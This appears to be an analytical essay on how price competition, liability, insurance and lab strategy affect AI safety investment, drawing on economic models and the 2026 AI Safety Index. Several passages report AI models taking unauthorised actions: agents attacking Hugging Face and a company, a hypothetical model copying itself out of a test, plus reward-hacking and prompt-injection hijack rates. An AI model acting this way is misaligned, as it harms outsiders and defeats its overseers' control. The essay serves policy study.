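If a seller can save 20 cents a unit by cheating on quality and the interest rate is 10% per period, it needs a margin of 2 cents a unit to make cheating unprofitable when buyers discover it after one period. The margin rises to 12 cents when discovery takes five periods and about 32 cents when it takes ten. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers tell one another about a cheat by the next period, and noted that the necessary price would be higher if word spread more slowly.

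A company that may not survive has less reason to protect its future sales. A company with a one-in-five chance of closing each period needs a margin of 32 cents when discovery takes three periods, the same margin a secure company needs when discovery takes ten.

If skimping has only a probability p of being discovered in each period, the condition becomes m ≥ sr/p. With the same s and r, a one-in-ten chance of discovery requires a margin of 20 cents on each dollar of sales, and a one-in-a-thousand chance requires $20, which is impossible. Reputation alone therefore can't make a company guard against very rare disasters, even if its own customers would be the victims.

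### What happens when the margin disappears?

If competition drives m to zero, the condition fails whenever skimping saves any money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins. That fits the theory, although some of those firms may simply have been short of cash.

But the margin that matters here is the gap between the price and the costs that a firm could recover by leaving the business, as Klein and Leffler measure it, rather than overall profit. A lab can't recover the money it spent training a model. If its price covers inference and gradually repays the training, the lab may make no profit overall and still have a great deal to lose from a scandal. A hosting company has less to lose because it can rent its chips to someone else. Price wars are therefore most dangerous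 to hidden safety spending at hosting companies and at developers whose prices have fallen close to the cost of inference.

*Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) shows that a market can settle at a price that covers all of a firm's costs and exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. No firm undercuts the others, because buyers would take a lower price as a sign of poor quality. AI customers have little reason to interpret a lower price that way, because better algorithms and chips lower prices every year. A lab that cut its safety budget and charged less would look much like one that had become more efficient.

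Even when commoditization removes the profit from a model, a company can still have profit at risk in another business. Microsoft might sell a model at cost and still worry that a serious failure would drive customers away from Azure. This gives a company a reason to spend on safety only if customers would punish its other business for the failure. Few people would leave Instagram because a stranger had misused one of Meta's open models.

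### Which safety properties can buyers see?

Customers who can judge quality can also protect other customers. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* points out that a firm may keep up its quality to retain the customers who can observe it. Suppose a seller offers everyone the same product, expects no repeat business, and could save 20 cents per unit by skimping on quality. If half of its customers would notice and refuse to buy, a margin of 20 cents per unit is enough to remove the incentive to skimp. If four in five would, the margin only needs to be 5 cents. An AI provider could avoid this pressure if it recognised the customers who run tests and gave everyone else a version of the model that is cheaper to run.

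The entries in the next table are inferences about a typical business customer.

| Property of the model | Who suffers first if it is missing | When the customer is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives correct answers in everyday work | The customer | Within days |
| Doesn't refuse harmless requests | The customer | Within days |
| Resists instructions that an attacker has planted | The customer | After an attack, or in a test |
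| Doesn't flatter its users | The user | Possibly never |
| Refuses to help build weapons | Outsiders | Probably never |
| Stays inside its test environment | Outsiders | Only if the incident becomes public |

Price competition rewards a developer for the first two properties because customers notice problems with them within days and can switch just as quickly. But it can also lead developers to reduce refusals in ways that make the model less safe, because customers notice a filter's mistakes long before any benefit.

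Customers could learn about the other properties by waiting for failures. Askell and colleagues warn that this leaves customers and the public exposed, particularly to irreversible failures. Waiting also weakens firms' incentive to be careful. Shapiro (1982) found in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that sellers who set their quality permanently choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it, because reputation rewards quality only after a delay.

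### Do competing customers demand safer models?

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about competition, partly because companies in the paper's economic model know how safe their AI is and pay for its accidents. One provider supplies an AI system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency suffers if its chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

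The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add safety data of its own, which suits its work better but helps only that agency. Finally, the agencies compete for travellers.

Competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from moving a traveller from one agency to another. If there are N agencies and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 to 1, an agency values a cut in its own costs more highly than the industry does by a factor of:

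(2 + γ(N – 2))/(2 – γ)

With five agencies and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, each agency aims for about 1.9 times the amount that would maximize the industry's profit.

Adding competitors doesn't always make AI safer. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 20%, because each sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents. The provider's incentive to invest in safety grows, however, because its safety data helps every agency that uses the model.

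The provider may still invest too little, because it has to share the benefit. Suppose it captures half of the gain from a deal through a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its data grows with the square root of the amount. As long as the agencies are adding data of their own, it collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. If it charges by the token instead, as most labs do for API access, it collects only about an eighth of the best amount in the five-agency example. A higher token fee makes each answer more expensive for the agency and loses the agency some business, which limits what the provider can charge.

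Together, the agencies would pay the provider for more safety work, but they bargain separately. Each makes up the shortfall itself, so the finished products may be no less safe, but all five pay for work the provider could have done once.

### Would a minimum standard or more providers help?

Suppose each agency wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety data, and the provider supplies 40, so the agency adds 60. If a regulator makes the provider supply 70, the agency adds only 30 and the total stays at 100. The rule may save money, but it makes the finished product safer only if it requires the provider to supply more than 100. A rule that requires 120 units in the finished product makes it safer however much the provider supplies, because the agency has to add the rest.

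Tsoy finds that neither kind of standard reduces total safety investment, whereas weak rules could backfire in an earlier model with a single customer. But both kinds can lower profits, and a very strict standard could make the agencies give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement, which would be hard to achieve for properties that even experts struggle to measure.

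Tsoy also sketches a case with several providers, in which competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged if switching is costly. This is because an agency's option to leave affects how it and its provider divide the gains, not how much an extra unit of safety is worth. That conclusion may be too strong, since a provider's return on safety data depends on how many customers use its model. Dividing the same agencies among more providers should therefore reduce what each provider spends on safety.

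In Tsoy's model, switching costs keep several providers in business. Full commoditization would remove those costs. Providers would then undercut one another until they earned nothing from serving customers and left the market, and the analysis would return to the case of a single provider. Real providers might survive on income from advertising or cloud computing, which the model leaves out.

Open models also give agencies a better alternative, which lowers fees. But an agency that uses one gets no continuing safety investment from a provider, so Tsoy expects total investment to be lower. This matters most when the provider would have invested more than the agencies were willing to pay for on their own.

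The model covers toxic replies, bad advice and similar errors that more training data can reduce, but Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that explains refunds correctly but almost none to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, so we can learn little about such safeguards from its spending on accuracy.

### Does cheap computing make AI safer?

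Safety tests use computing power, so cheaper chips let a lab run more tests. But the lab can also use the chips to build a more capable model, which may be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this trade-off in a race where each lab divides its computing power between performance and safety.

In the model, a 1% increase in safety computing improves safety by α%, and a 1% increase in performance computing improves performance by β%. Each 1% improvement in performance reduces safety by θ%. When the labs are identical, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β. In that case, cheaper computing makes a safe outcome less likely.

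For example, let α and β both be one half, and suppose a lab has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. Computing then becomes cheap enough that the lab uses four times as much for both safety and performance, which doubles its performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster falls to about 82% if θ is 2, but rises to about 93% if θ is one half.

Nobody knows the value of θ for future AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they got larger, which hints that safety can keep up. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether a lab can control a system that finds security flaws better than its testers do.

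Jensen and colleagues also consider giving one lab cheaper computing than its rivals, as a cloud company might do for a partner. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can therefore be careful. A modest discount can make disaster more likely. They found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove them in general.

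In the model, labs compete for a fixed prize and don't sell anything. But in a price war, rivals may force a lab to pass the savings from cheaper computing on to customers. Each safety test would still cost less, but the lab wouldn't have a larger margin to protect or more money for its safety team.

### Who protects people who never bought the product?

If a criminal uses the travel agencies' model to attack a hospital, the victims can't punish anyone by taking their business elsewhere. Trout therefore expects the market to do much less to prevent harm to outsiders than harm to customers. Even customers are only partly protected, because a firm's reputation becomes a weaker incentive when there are more competitors or their products are more alike, and commoditization brings both. However, Trout also reports economic models in which firms with very similar products spend too much on safety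 because each hopes to take customers from the others, which is the same business-stealing effect as in Tsoy's model.

Competition for customers doesn't protect outsiders, since a safeguard that helps only them doesn't attract customers. One of Trout's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they attacked Hugging Face, and lower prices or more satisfied customers would not have prevented the attack.

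The severity of the harm matters too. A coding agent might introduce a fault that shuts down a customer's whole platform. The customer would have a strong reason to avoid that, but a small developer might gamble on it never happening. If poor sales have brought a firm close to bankruptcy, spending on precautions may threaten its survival sooner than an accident would.

### Can liability replace the lost margin?

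Suppose that a court makes a seller pay a penalty of F when buyers discover that it has skimped. The condition for honesty becomes:

m + rF ≥ s((1 + r)^T – 1)

With s at 20 cents, r at 10% and no margin, a penalty of 20 cents per dollar of sales is enough if discovery takes one period. If discovery takes ten periods, the penalty has to be about $3.19, more than three periods' revenue. A smaller penalty can still help if the company also earns a margin, because the two incentives add up. The same formula applies to harm to outsiders if they can trace the harm to the seller and win in court. Customers' reactions alone would not impose that penalty.

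How the law divides liability between a provider and the companies that use its model matters less. In Tsoy's analysis, if a regulator moves part of those companies' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges them higher fees and safety stays the same. New liability, added to what the companies already bear, increases safety investment when they can prevent most accidents. If most accidents are unavoidable, it mainly makes AI less profitable, which reduces investment. The result about shifting liability applies only when the companies deal with each other, because a developer that gives away its weights has no fee to raise.

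Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent damage it couldn't pay for. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a model causes $10 billion of damage, and precautions costing $5 million a year would prevent it. The precautions are worth buying because they prevent an average of $10 million of damage a year. But a company that could pay only $1 billion expects to lose just $1 million a year from the disaster, so on average it saves money by skipping them. A long price war makes this problem worse by leaving companies with fewer assets.

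### What can insurers and large buyers do?

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. If an insurer covers the full $10 billion and charges careless companies $10 million a year but careful ones very little, a company will buy the $5 million of precautions. The law has to require the insurance, because a company has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay. Research on environmental damage cited by Trout, including a study of drilling companies, suggests that such requirements can improve safety.

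Insurers can also pay for research that competing labs neglect. A $50 million research programme adds 50 cents to the cost of each million tokens for a lab that sells 100 trillion tokens, but $2.50 for one that sells 20 trillion. An industry with more competitors may therefore do less of this research, even if its total sales stay the same. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and develops safety technology. An insurer that covers several AI labs could fund similar research, because it gains from fewer accidents whichever lab wins the most customers.

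Insurance can also make a company careless, since someone else pays for the damage. Insurers try to prevent this by inspecting their clients, making them pay part of each claim, and refusing to cover the worst risks. But critics of relying on insurers point to cases where insurers underpriced a risk to win customers. Price competition can then weaken the insurer's safety checks, as it does the developer's.

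Trout proposes requiring leading developers to insure only their catastrophic risks, through a specialised insurer that they would ideally own together. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. A single insurer would avoid a price war in premiums, but it would have little experience to help it estimate the chance of a disaster. As Askell and colleagues note, some disasters would also be too large for any insurer to cover, so insurance can't replace rules that prevent them.

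Large buyers can change developers' incentives without a new law. A bank, for example, could require independent test results and prompt notice of incidents. If regular testing cut the time to discovery from ten periods to one, the margin needed to keep a developer honest would fall from 32 cents to 2 cents. Developers could still compete on price, but one that failed the tests could no longer win the bank's business by charging less.

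A government, unlike a bank, may require the models it buys to protect outsiders as well as itself. A developer that wants both public and private customers may then find it cheaper to sell everyone that safer model. But if private customers dislike the extra safeguards, the developer can sell them a separate version.

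## Do firms that expect commoditization behave less safely than firms that chase AGI?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers. The nonprofit thinks competition may reward profits over safety, so it publishes grades twice a year in the hope that public comparison will make companies worry about their reputations. The labs that most openly chase AGI generally get better grades than companies that give models away, but it is much less clear that the firms' expectations are the reason.

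### How do the companies compare?

Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence from before 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

The table shows the overall result and two of the six areas. Risk assessment covers how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and current harms covers how its products have behaved so far. The last two columns concern a pledge that many developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks explaining which severe risks they would not accept and how they would avoid them.

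| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Signed the Seoul pledge | Full framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | No | No |
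| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | Yes | No |

All four companies without a full framework became known for their open models. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledge, which has no penalty for breaking it.

xAI doesn't fit the pattern. Elon Musk has often said that it is trying to build AGI, and it has published a framework. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds.

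The better frameworks have a similar weakness. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a release. No company scored above D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also highlights the finding that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

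Companies differ in much the same way in what they publish when they release a model. The experts praised OpenAI for testing a broad range of dangers and Anthropic for publishing the instructions that shape its models' behaviour. xAI published nothing on whether its models could automate AI research. But Google has published a model card weeks late, and Meta released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, so both kinds of firm sometimes publish safety documents late.

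### How much of the gap is paperwork?

Current harms is the only one of the six areas that concentrates on results, and Z.ai and Alibaba both score C- in it, ahead of Meta's D-. Three other areas, which make up half of the overall score, depend heavily on what a company has documented about its frameworks, governance and products. A developer that tested its models carefully but published nothing would get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' reports as truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores are not certifications of how safely a model performs.

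The institute also sent every company a survey, and the five that answered took the five highest places. xAI, which had answered in earlier years but not this time, fell from fourth place to seventh. Companies with little to report may be less willing to reply. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't, so answering can't raise a score very much by itself.

Some indicators count against open models almost by definition. One is whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which no developer can do once the weights are public. The removal of safeguards is a real danger of open models, but the grade reflects the decision to publish as well as the care a company took. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, though a company can reject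 that policy and still test its models well.

Tests of the models themselves show a less clear pattern. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are closed, also did badly, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

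Google had the best results when testers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. They hijacked its Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models. Argon is Google's flagship and Flash belongs to its cheaper line, so a company may take more care over some products than others. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations independently, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for another group to repeat the tests.

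### Did better documents prevent incidents?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all took unauthorised actions against real systems. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents elsewhere, including at his own company. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company while Irregular was testing it. The experts' evidence ended in early June, so their grades don't cover the incidents companies disclosed over the summer.

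These four companies had the best frameworks and the most thorough tests of the nine, but these were not enough. The companies below them aren't necessarily safer, because labs with very capable models run more tests in which something can go badly wrong, and may be more likely to notice and report it when it does.

Suppose a careful lab runs 10,000 risky tests, has a serious incident in one of every 2,000, and reports all five. A careless company runs 500 tests, has a serious incident in one of every 100, and reports only one of its five. The public hears of five incidents at the careful lab and one at the careless company, although each of the careless company's tests was 20 times as likely to cause one. The developer of an open model may also never learn what copies of it do on other people's computers.

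### Which companies want to slow down?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could inspect how it trains models as well as the finished product. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

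Anthropic took the first step without waiting for anyone else, which was new. In July, the Future of Life Institute had complained that the labs' earlier calls for a pause all depended on rivals in several countries stopping at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced some form of this. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow. He thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

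Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him as saying that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, partly because labs may be liable for harm. He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without asking its rivals to do the same. The delay is a fair example of a company slowing down without an agreement, although outsiders can't tell how much of it Meta also needed to improve the product.

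Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg also expects trust and alignment to become the main difference between agents. If he is right, models won't become fully interchangeable, and a company could win customers by being safer. That incentive should help with agents that ignore their users' instructions, but it would do little for outsiders, whose injuries customers rarely see.

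He offered a different commitment, to use the "significant majority" of Meta's computing to serve people instead of racing towards self-improvement. But committing a share of computing doesn't limit how fast Meta can pursue self-improvement, because its total computing can grow. If 30% of the $145 billion that Meta may invest in 2026 went towards self-improvement, that would be $43.5 billion, and the sum could double the next year without any change in the share.

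| Company | Leader's view of a coordinated slowdown | Signed the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Yes |
| OpenAI | Supports it | Yes |
| Google | The head of its DeepMind lab supports it | Yes |
| xAI | Supports it, but doubts research will slow | Yes |
| Microsoft | Supports it | No |
| Nvidia | Sees no need to choose between speed and safety | Yes |
| Meta | Rejects it | Yes |

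A company's expectations about commoditization don't fully explain its views on slowing down. Microsoft's Satya Nadella thinks models are becoming commodities, yet Punto Informatico lists him among those who want to slow down. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the race slowed.

Self-interest could explain support for a slowdown as well as opposition to it. The blogger Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that a slowdown would help them stay there. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and action against unauthorised distillation, both of which would hold back cheaper competitors. But Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported him, even though their labs are behind.

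Other labs can probably still slow down without Meta, though some people think its refusal makes a slowdown impossible. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) describes the "weakest link" argument, that one company which keeps going forces all the others to keep up. But OpenAI and Anthropic suspended parts of their training in August without Meta's agreement, and a lab that slows down at least removes some of the danger from its own research. Government refusals may matter more. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's leader called it a "Cold War playbook".

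The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoided this disagreement by setting no limit on speed. A firm can promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight whether it hopes to win a decisive prize or to make models cheap. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signature is weak evidence of how a company will behave when an auditor's objection would delay a launch.

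### Is it what a firm expects, or something else?

Size explains little of the difference in grades. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, scores almost the same as Z.ai, which is tiny by comparison. Meta is far richer than Anthropic but scores half as much.

A company's country may matter more. All three Chinese companies score below 1, and the institute thinks their ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership. But American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, and a French company received the lowest grade.

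The grades match capability much better. The three companies with the highest grades were also, broadly, the three with the strongest models. A lab whose model can find unknown security flaws has more to test, and more reason to expect attention from regulators. This makes it hard to separate the effect of what a company expects from the effect of how capable its models are. Most of the companies say they want to build AGI, so the next table attempts this separation by using their release policies instead as a rough guide to what they expect. It leaves out Meta, which has changed course.

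| | Leading in mid-2026 | Behind in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its best models closed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind: average score 2.32 | xAI: 0.65 |
| Publishes most of its models | None | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral: average score 0.64 |

Among the companies that were behind, the average score did not differ by release policy. This is weak evidence, since xAI is a single company and its owner's habits may explain its grade. A bigger problem is that no leading lab publishes most of its models, so nobody can observe how a company would behave if it expected commoditization and was also ahead.

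Expectations may also affect safety independently of competition. People who expect AGI soon often expect it to be both very valuable and very dangerous. Amodei wrote in a November essay that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed. The experts found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. A company that thinks of a model as an ordinary product has less reason to ask whether it could escape control, so it may do less work on that risk even without pressure from rivals.

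Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also argues that a lab can use its success to start a "race to the top" on safety. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* approves of the tactic but points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. It adds that a lab could set the same example from second place. If so, a company doesn't have to chase a decisive prize to raise its competitors' standards.

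### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Experts are worried about competition between AI companies, whatever the companies are competing for. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts gave races for "strategic or economic advantage" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This category of race includes price wars as well as races to AGI. The ratings are expert opinion and don't show how competitors actually behave.

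*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence on behaviour. Two researchers paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward a step and a half and earned them more points right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, while a player could earn at most 2.4 points in a single round.

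A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

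The rules may help explain why the higher risk did not make people more careful. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. Even in the 90% version, that choice carries only a 10% risk and raises a player's expected payoff from 59 points to about 99.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that players copied each other. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had roughly 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

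The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. One of the researchers received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety grades.

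Unlike these players, executives answer to boards, employ safety staff and usually have weeks to decide. A careless lab can also harm people outside the race, whereas an Unsafe choice in the game could hurt only the player who made it. The winner's prize was the same in every version and much larger than what players earned along the way, so the game resembles a race for a decisive prize. To study commoditization, researchers would have to shrink the prize or pay the runner-up, and see whether people chose Safe more often.

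The finding about copying is probably the most relevant to real labs. OpenAI's rules let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and some of the labs that weakened their promises to pause also made those promises depend on what competitors do. Carelessness could spread this way in a commodity market too, since firms would only need to see a rival taking shortcuts.

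### What does Meta's change of strategy show?

Meta is the closest case to a natural experiment. In 2024, Zuckerberg's argument for giving models away assumed that no company would hold a lead for long. In June 2025, he set out to lead the race to superintelligence. Meta was still a very large American advertising company, so its size and country can't explain any change in its behaviour.

Meta's safety grade was D in the summer 2025 edition, as Stocktwits reported, and D again that December, when Fortune (2025) listed it sixth of eight companies. By July 2026 it had risen to D+. Among the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta's grade rose, and four fell. By this measure at least, chasing superintelligence did not make Meta less careful.

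The improvement was small, however, and has other possible causes. The experts credited Meta with a more detailed framework, but Meta published it as American and European legal deadlines approached. Its newest model was also closed when the experts collected their evidence. Although its framework was more detailed, Meta had weakened its promise to pause, and the experts criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

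It is also hard to separate the effect of Meta's new expectation from the effect of its rank. Zuckerberg changed strategy after Llama 4 disappointed, so Meta began to chase superintelligence just when it had fallen behind. Either the new expectation or the lower rank could have changed how Meta treated safety.

In an October 2026 interview, Zuckerberg said that Meta had reached the frontier with its two Muse Wonder models. Forlini reports that the testing company Vals ranked one of them first on cybersecurity tasks. Zuckerberg again rejected a slowdown in the same interview, which is some evidence that Meta had not opposed one only because it was behind. But the interview took place within days of the models' launch, and he may not yet have felt that Meta's position was secure.

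The next edition of the index should be more informative, because Meta will probably be near the front and publishing weights again when the experts grade it. If its grade rises well above D+, being behind would look like a better explanation for open developers' low grades than their belief that models will become commodities.
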